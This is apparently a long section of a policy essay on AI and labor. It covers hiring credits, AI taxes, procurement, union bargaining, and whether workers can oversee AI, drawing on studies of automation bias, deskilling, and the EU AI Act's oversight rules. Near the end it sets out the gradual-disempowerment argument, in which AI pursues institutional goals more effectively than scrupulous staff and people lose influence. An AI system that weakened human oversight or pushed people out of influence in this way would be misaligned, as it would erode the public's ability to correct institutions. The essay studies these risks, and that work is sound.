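During the 2009 recession, France limited the cost of its hiring credit by making it temporary and offering it only to very small firms that hired low-paid workers. Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, found that it raised employment and had no effect on wages. They estimate that a permanent credit would have cost much more per job, because employers would have anticipated it and wages would have had time to adjust. This suggests that hiring credits suit a sudden loss of junior jobs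 better than a slow decline, though the study doesn't cover cases where AI can do the subsidized work.

### A tax that follows wages

A government that chooses a tax or subsidy now has to guess whether AI will replace workers or complement them. Choi and Connell argue in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that no fixed policy is safe. In their model, a tax designed for AI that replaces labor causes large losses if AI turns out to complement it, and a subsidy fails if AI turns out to replace labor.

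One proposal is a tax on AI use that rises when real wages fall and becomes a subsidy when they rise. An independent body would set the rate based on changes in wages or in unemployment caused by AI. Congress would also equalize tax rates on labor and capital. Of the policies compared, only this rule improves welfare in both scenarios.

The rule needs a reliable measure of AI's effect on workers, but economists have not agreed on one. An official might set a substantial tax based on payroll data about young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, but almost none based on the government's household survey. Real wages also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, as they did in the United States when inflation rose in 2021 and 2022.

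Average wages can also be misleading. If pay for the last human tasks rises sharply just before machines take them over, as in Restrepo's model, a rule based on wages would subsidize AI when workers were about to lose out, and start taxing it soon afterwards. Still, unlike a fixed rate, a formula would not require Congress to pass a new law each time the evidence changed.

### Buying tools for hospitals and schools

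Public purchasing avoids some of these problems. The government already pays for much of American health care and schooling, so it can ask for better tools without first proving that private firms are making a mistake.

A school system could test a tool before buying it for every school. For example, it could randomly choose 100 schools to receive the classroom tool that Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop, and compare their pupils' results and teachers' hours with those at 100 other schools. It could also check whether teachers using the tool did better than the tool's recommendations alone. Developers would then have a reason to build tools that improve teaching rather than tools that look impressive in a demonstration.

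Payment rules matter as much as the choice of product. If an insurer pays a hospital a fixed fee per patient, the hospital keeps whatever it saves by employing fewer nurses. If the insurer also pays for nurse-led follow-up visits, the hospital earns more from a tool that lets nurses handle more patients. This rule could also lead hospitals to schedule visits that patients don't need.

Subsidies can spread software without ensuring that it helps the people who use it, as the American program for electronic health records did. Sinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, observed 57 doctors and found that they spent 27 percent of the office day face to face with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work. Paper records took time too, so not all of this burden was new. The government paid for adoption and achieved it, but a program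 to put AI in clinics would need to pay for a result, such as more time with patients.

A school or hospital under budget pressure may use a good AI assistant to cut staff, whatever the funder intended. The funder could require the institution to keep its staff for some years, but that would also stop it from saving money where the tool made a job unnecessary.

### Grants and prizes

Research funding addresses the problem that one developer's work teaches its rivals. In the example of the mechanics' assistant, where only the first product lost money, a grant of slightly more than $1 million would start the whole series. But officials don't know developers' real costs, and a company that would have built the assistant anyway has an incentive to say it needs a grant.

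A prize reduces that risk because the government pays only for success. In 2004 the US defense research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle completed eight miles. The agency doubled the prize, and in 2005 five vehicles finished. Much of the driverless car industry grew out of the teams that took part, so one of the best-known prizes in AI helped automate driving.

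A prize for a tool that makes workers more valuable is harder to judge than a prize for a car that crosses a desert, because pay and hiring take years to respond and also depend on how employers use the tool. A prize could instead reward something measurable in a few weeks, such as how many more faults certified mechanics find with the tool than either they or the tool find alone. That would reward human-AI synergy, but it would not guarantee higher pay, since the mechanics might still face more competition or demand for their work might not grow.

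### Licensing and competition

Looser licensing rules would help less expert workers use AI to do more. In many US states, nurse practitioners need some form of supervision by a doctor to diagnose and treat patients, so even a very good diagnostic tool doesn't let them work independently. When states removed such restrictions, patients had more frequent checkups and used emergency rooms less for conditions that regular care can control, according to *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018).

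That evidence predates generative AI and covers nurses with years of training, so it doesn't support letting an untrained person with a chatbot treat patients. Licensing reform is also an expertise-leveling policy, which helps patients and nurses but somewhat hurts doctors.

Antitrust enforcement would address the power of large AI developers over start-ups that want to sell different kinds of tools. Officials could block a developer from buying a promising rival, or stop it from favoring its own products on its platform. They know how to do this, and they wouldn't have to predict how a tool will affect jobs.

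But competition doesn't necessarily favor workers, because it lowers the price of AI that replaces people as well as AI that assists them. If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right, more competition among the firms that use AI also leads to more excess automation. Antitrust is therefore a good way to make AI cheaper and more varied, but it may not lead to AI that complements labor.

### What the Hollywood writers negotiated

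Workers can also bargain over how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios may not require writers to use AI, and writers may use it only if the studio agrees. Studios must tell writers when material they give them was produced by AI. AI output does not count as literary or source material when studios decide a writer's credit and pay.

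The rule on pay removes a studio's incentive to use AI to lower a writer's fee. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $35,000 for rewriting an existing one. Without the rule, it could generate a weak draft with AI and hire a writer to fix it for $35,000. Under the agreement, having AI write the first draft doesn't lower the writer's fee. The studio can still use AI to help the writer produce a better script.

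The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, but it could not make studios order more series. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, when studios were cutting back and the strike had interrupted production. The agreement also doesn't bind companies outside it, which could use AI to make films that compete with the studios'.

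Few American workers could negotiate such terms, since only about 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to a union. Bargaining can also preserve jobs that are no longer needed. Unions can instead ask for a share of the gains from automation, as West Coast dockworkers did in 1960. Their union let employers introduce labor-saving machinery in return for about $5 million a year paid into a fund for guaranteed wages and early retirement. Both sides gained because mechanization saved far more than the fund cost.

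Governments can also try to influence companies by requiring them to give workers seats on their boards. Germany required stock corporations to give workers a third of supervisory board seats until 1994, when it dropped the rule for new companies. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Contrary to what some critics expect, those with worker directors invested more in buildings and machines. They also outsourced less, and pay differed little. However, the study predates AI that can do office work.

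### Paying workers for their data

Paying for data would address the complaint that firms use experts' work to train AI that may replace them. Under US copyright law, however, the employer usually owns what employees write as part of their jobs, so a contract or a new law would have to give workers a claim.

A claim might still be worth little to a worker who bargains alone. Suppose a company has 1,000 support agents and needs the chat records of only 100 to train a good tool. It will pass over an agent who asks for $5,000 and choose one who asks for less, and the price will fall towards zero. If the agents negotiate together, they can ask for a share of what the tool is worth. Employees can do that through a union, but US antitrust law can treat freelance translators or illustrators who agree on a price as an illegal cartel.

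Paying people to share what they know could improve AI systems and make experts more willing to help build them. It would not necessarily favor AI that complements workers, since a company could buy the records to automate the job. The Hollywood agreement did not settle whether studios owe anything for training AI on union members' scripts, though the union reserved the right to argue that such training is prohibited.

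### Applying Gans's test

Gans asks what the market misprices and whether a proposal corrects it. The answer varies a good deal between instruments.

| Instrument | What the market may misprice | How well the instrument targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | The loss when displaced workers earned more than they could elsewhere | Poorly, since it also taxes robots that displace nobody |
| Token tax | AI fees, which carry no payroll tax | Fairly well at a low rate, but assistants pay it too |
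| Training credit | Skills that will benefit a later employer | Well, if the training is real |
| Grants and prizes | Lessons that rivals can copy | Well, if the tool is new and would not exist otherwise |
| Antitrust | Products and prices under market power | Well, but cheaper AI may replace more people |
| Looser licensing | Services that rules make scarce | Directly, because the rules cause the problem |
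| Worker bargaining | Automation that firms choose in order to weaken staff | Well where unions exist |
| Payment for data | Expert work that trains AI for no extra pay | Only if workers have a legal claim and can bargain together |
| Public purchasing | Possibly nothing, because the government is the customer | Depends on whether it pays for results |

By this test, training credits and research grants have a stronger case than taxes on AI, because economists already agree that firms underinvest in skills and knowledge that others can use. Gans would still ask how large the subsidy should be, and there is no good estimate for AI.

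The test also leaves out another reason to intervene. Guerreiro and colleagues justify a robot tax in a model where every price is right, because the government can't send money directly to the workers who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz argue for steering technology for much the same reason. In both papers, the case for intervening depends less on finding a mispriced good than on how much money is lost when governments try to compensate people afterwards.

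## Would people kept in production oversee AI effectively?

One argument for keeping people in production, apart from their pay, is that they can oversee AI. People who do a job know what good work looks like, so they can notice an AI system's mistakes, and because the work passes through their hands, they can refuse to send it on. An accountant who still prepares accounts, for example, would protect clients from bad software. This works only if the employer is willing to pay for checking and lets workers say no, and if workers notice errors and keep the skill they need to do so.

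### When checking is worth its cost

A firm gains from having a person check an AI system's output if

p × d × L > c

where p is the share of outputs with a serious error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is what an uncaught error costs the firm, and c is the cost of one review.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle claims. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour spends eight minutes on each claim, which costs $4, and catches 60 percent of the errors. Each error that gets through costs the insurer $500 and costs customers and other outsiders another $4,500.

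| AI's error rate | Value of a $4 review to the insurer | Value of the review to society |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6.00 | $60 |
| 1% | $3.00 | $30 |
| 0.5% | $1.50 | $15 |
| 0.1% | $0.30 | $3 |

As the AI improves, the insurer stops checking once the error rate falls below about 1.3 percent, even though checking benefits society until the rate falls to about 0.13 percent.

The insurer could have people review only some of the claims. If the AI can flag the tenth of claims that contain 80 percent of its errors, the error rate in that tenth is 4 percent when the overall rate is 0.5 percent. Reviewing a flagged claim is then worth $12 to the insurer, so it would keep a few reviewers for those claims.

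Human reviewers also have to compete with software. If a second AI system catches 40 percent of the errors for 5 cents a claim, the error rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, and a person's review is then worth only 90 cents to the insurer. The formula also leaves out the correct decisions that a reviewer overrules, which can cancel the benefit of review when the AI is more accurate than the person.

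### What people miss when AI is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms. People may follow a system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the system raised no alert. Doctors have done both in experiments.

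*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
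|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to hospitals, because no patient was at risk and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The figures show that bad advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so at work.

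Another experiment tested how well people detect cancers that the AI misses. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small, and its test cases contained unusually many errors.

Warning people about the problem may not solve it. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites work by Shaw and Nave in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident even after the AI had erred. People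 are not especially gullible about machines, though. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

Rare errors are harder to find than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If people who review AI behave the same way, d falls along with p. In the insurance example, suppose reviewers catch only 30 percent of errors once the error rate falls to 0.5 percent. A review is then worth 75 cents to the insurer and $7.50 to society.

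Airports deal with this problem by adding fake images of weapons to the baggage scans that screeners see. An employer could likewise plant known errors among an AI system's outputs. Reviewers would then have something to find, and the employer could measure how many of the planted errors they catch.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Reviewers also have their own reasons to stop checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a worker who can accept the AI's answer or make an effort to work out the right one. Suppose the worker would give up at most a tenth of the reward for being right to avoid that effort. The worker then checks only if the AI has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 88 percent of the time, the worker checks every case and is always right. If the AI is right 92 percent of the time, the worker checks nothing and accuracy falls to 92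 percent. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although the example assumes that checking always finds the right answer.

Before ChatGPT existed, Dell'Acqua tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international test of adult skills. The recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AI systems, and those with AI knew roughly how accurate their system was.

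| Help given to recruiters | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | How often they followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds | |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| AI that was almost always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but the difference on a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence was roughly at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

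Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the two systems differed by only a few words. Collins also points out that the better AI alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, while recruiters using it were right about 74 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people look less carefully when they trust an AI, but it does little to show that employers should give them a worse one.

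### When a person can check the output

People using AI can be better at finding problems when its output is easy to check. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, the standard method. They also did 44 percent less reading. About as many cancers appeared between screenings in both groups, so there was no sign that radiologists using AI were missing more.

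Sánchez suggests that AI is more useful when people can easily check its advice. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a fluent written diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. No trial has directly tested this explanation. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) similarly lists verifiability among its six conditions for genuine augmentation. Output is verifiable if a qualified person can inspect it and spot a failure.

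Other failures show up only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw individual alerts, so they couldn't tell how often the system failed. Counting the results probably revealed the problem better than hiring more doctors would have.

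### How workers lose the skill to check

Even a good reviewer may get worse after years of letting AI do the work. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this with a worker whose skill, S, grows with practice and fades without it. If AI does a share u of the work, skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = κ × [M × (1 − u) − S]

where M is the worker's full potential and κ is how quickly people learn and forget. Skill stops changing when S equals M × (1 − u), so an analyst who gives AI half the work ends up with half of their potential skill.

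In the version of the model where AI helps skilled and unskilled workers equally, daily output is S + αu − γu², where α measures how much the AI adds and γ reflects people handing over the easiest tasks first. Suppose a worker produces 100 units a day unaided, α is 95, γ is 100 and κ is 0.3 a year. The worker expects a ten-year career and the manager expects to leave in three years, so they would choose different amounts of AI.

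| Who decides | Share of work given to AI | Output at first | Skill in the long run | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Worker | 10% | 108.5 | 90 | 98.5 |
| Manager | 24% | 117 | 76 | 93 |

The worker accepts a small loss later in return for higher output now. Under the manager's choice, output stays above the old level of 100 for about four years, and the manager has left by the time it falls below that. The worker's career output, with later years counting for less, is then about 1 percent lower than without AI. Caosun and Aral call this an augmentation trap, in which the worker ends up worse off than if the employer had never adopted AI. In their own example, where AI helps skilled workers more, the difference is similar. The manager would use AI for 26 percent of the work and the worker would use it for 14 percent.

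The effect can also divide a workforce by skill. If AI helps less skilled workers much more than skilled ones, beginners use it heavily, learn less and then depend on it more. In one of the paper's illustrations, workers who start with less than a third of their potential skill eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential.

The model behind the trap assumes that the AI doesn't improve. If it soon does the whole job better than the worker ever could, the lost skill no longer reduces output. But the loss still matters for oversight, because the worker can no longer tell when the AI is wrong. Managers may not notice the loss. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends the model to whole firms, points out that output and wage savings can both rise whether or not a firm is losing its skills, and recommends testing staff without AI from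 time to time.

More reliable AI can make skills harder to maintain. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) assumes that people learn both from useful AI output and from taking over when the AI fails. In its model, the largest share of a skill gap that a worker can close in one period is proportional to π × (1 − π), where π is the chance that the AI works. This product is 0.25 for an AI that works half the time, 0.09 for one that works 90 percent of the time and about 0.01 for one that works 99 percent of the time. The largest share is therefore about 25 times smaller at 99 percent reliability than at 50 percent.

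### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. The doctors may have lost skill or vigilance, but the researchers did not randomly assign the AI, and the mix of patients may have changed.

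A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After researchers removed the AI |
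|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The results for the experienced doctors make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The two studies also measured different things. The Polish study counted adenomas of every size, including the small ones that AI is particularly good at finding, while the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 millimeters. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is therefore weaker than the Polish result alone suggests.

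Beginners learning to program may face a bigger risk. In a randomized trial for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn unfamiliar programming tools, with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The largest difference was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person would need to oversee an AI programmer. The trial covered a single session, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up with practice.

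According to Caosun and Aral's summary of the trial, the programmers who delegated the coding to the AI learned the least. Those who stayed mentally engaged learned more, but still less than the group without AI. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so some of the gap between those who delegated and those who stayed engaged may reflect which programmers chose each approach.

### Producing with AI and approving its output

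These findings suggest an important difference between producing work with AI and only approving what the AI has done. A lawyer might work out the argument of a contract and have AI draft the clauses, or might click "approve" on fifty finished contracts a day. Many employers would call both arrangements human oversight.

There is moderate evidence that a lawyer who works out the argument will oversee AI better than one who only approves its answer. People who form their own view have something to compare with the AI's answer, and they keep practicing the skill they need to check it. Approvers get little practice and rarely come across errors. The best test would be to randomly assign people to produce or approve for several years and then compare how many errors they catch, but researchers have not done this.

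Taking part in the work is not enough to make workers effective overseers. The Polish doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment read every image. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which classifies risks from workplace AI agents, finds that 97 percent of its scenarios about eroding skills involve augmentation instead of automation. Most of these scenarios describe workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't show how common the problem is.

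Employers could preserve skills by giving people some work that AI could do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes software that tracks what junior staff can do, gives them tasks slightly beyond their current ability and gradually withdraws the AI's help. If handling an insurance claim by hand costs $10 and reviewing the AI's decision costs $4, doing one claim in twenty by hand adds 30 cents to the average cost of a claim. That is small compared with the $15 that each review is worth to society at an error rate of 0.5 percent. But an insurer that gets only $1.50 from each $4 review has already stopped paying for reviews, so it has no reason to pay for practice.

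Handling one claim in twenty by hand may also be too little practice. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who did only 5 percent of the work themselves would end up with 5 percent of their potential skill. This is probably too pessimistic for skills that people keep for years, such as riding a bicycle, but may be closer to the truth for judgments that depend on recent cases.

A worker who notices an error must also be free to act on it. Stopping a process causes a delay that the manager sees immediately, while an error that gets through may never be traced to the person who approved it. A reviewer with a target of 60 claims an hour therefore has good reason to approve a doubtful one. Producers can often object more easily because the work can't go out until they finish it. A reviewer may not have that power if the software sends the result automatically when nobody responds.

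### Laws that require human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

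These rules do not yet apply. EU lawmakers postponed them from August 2, 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts. Companies can generally keep selling a system that was on the market before the relevant date without meeting the rules, unless they significantly change its design.

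Article 14 addresses the right problem but doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch or how long each review should take. The trial with the AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness alone may not protect people from bad advice. The article also doesn't require a company to keep people in production, since one trained reviewer with a stop button might be enough to comply.

Green reviewed 41 laws and policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that officials can use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can avoid the first kind of rule by having someone approve every decision without reading it. The second kind depends on people knowing when to overrule an algorithm, and most research finds that they don't. Green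 argues that such policies can make a bad algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors to junior staff.

Green proposes instead that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. This would force agencies to measure d instead of assuming it. It would also delay useful systems, which would do harm if the officials they replace make more errors than the software. Oversight can work in some cases. Green cites a study in which American child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that predicts risks to children.

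Liability could give private firms a similar reason to check. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, the insurer would pay for reviews only if an uncaught error cost it at least $1,333. Its own loss is $500, so courts would have to make it pay about 19 percent of the $4,500 that outsiders lose. If customers rarely discover errors or find it too expensive to sue, and the insurer pays only 10 percent, a review is worth $2.85 to the insurer, less than the $4 it costs.

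Liability also leaves the firm free to choose the cheapest way to reduce harm, which may be better software instead of more reviewers. A rule that excused the firm whenever a person had signed off would instead let it protect itself by paying someone to approve everything.

Courts may also hold the worker responsible. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following wrong AI advice or for ignoring correct advice, because the medical profession has not yet settled when using AI is standard practice. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. If the worker bears the risk but the employer sets the pace of work, liability won't give the employer a reason to allow more time for each case.

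### Does being needed for work give people influence?

Workers may also exert a kind of oversight over society, because governments and companies depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, broadens Brynjolfsson's argument that people no longer needed for production would lose influence. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies need them to make things. Workers can strike, officials can refuse orders and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

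Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, even if nobody intends to exclude them. AI may also pursue existing goals, such as profit or the survival of a government, more effectively than staff who have qualms about them. Changes in one area then make the others worse. For example, a government that depends on taxing companies with few workers has reason to pass the laws those companies want. They fear that people could eventually lose the ability to reverse these changes. Unlike many warnings about AI, this one could come true without an AI system seizing power or anyone planning the outcome.

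Evidence from some oil-dependent countries partly supports this idea. Political scientists have argued that their governments are less responsive to citizens because they can raise money without taxing many of them. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend much on taxing work. Researchers also disagree about how much of the pattern is due to oil.

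History also gives reasons to doubt that being needed is enough to gain influence. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and denied them almost every right. People can also have influence without working. Retired people produce little for the market, yet in many democracies they vote at high rates and governments protect their pensions. They may owe some of that influence to younger relatives who work and to the taxes they once paid, so they might not keep it if hardly anyone worked.

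AI could also help citizens hold institutions to account, for example by letting a tenant contest an unfair eviction without paying a lawyer. Whether this would make up for a loss of bargaining power depends on who controls the AI and whether courts still take citizens' claims seriously.

Even if the argument is right, keeping people in production would protect their influence only if they could stop something important by leaving. Pilots can ground an airline, partly because regulators require them in the cockpit. If an insurer's claims reviewers went on strike, the insurer could skip the review and keep paying claims, unless a law required a person's approval.
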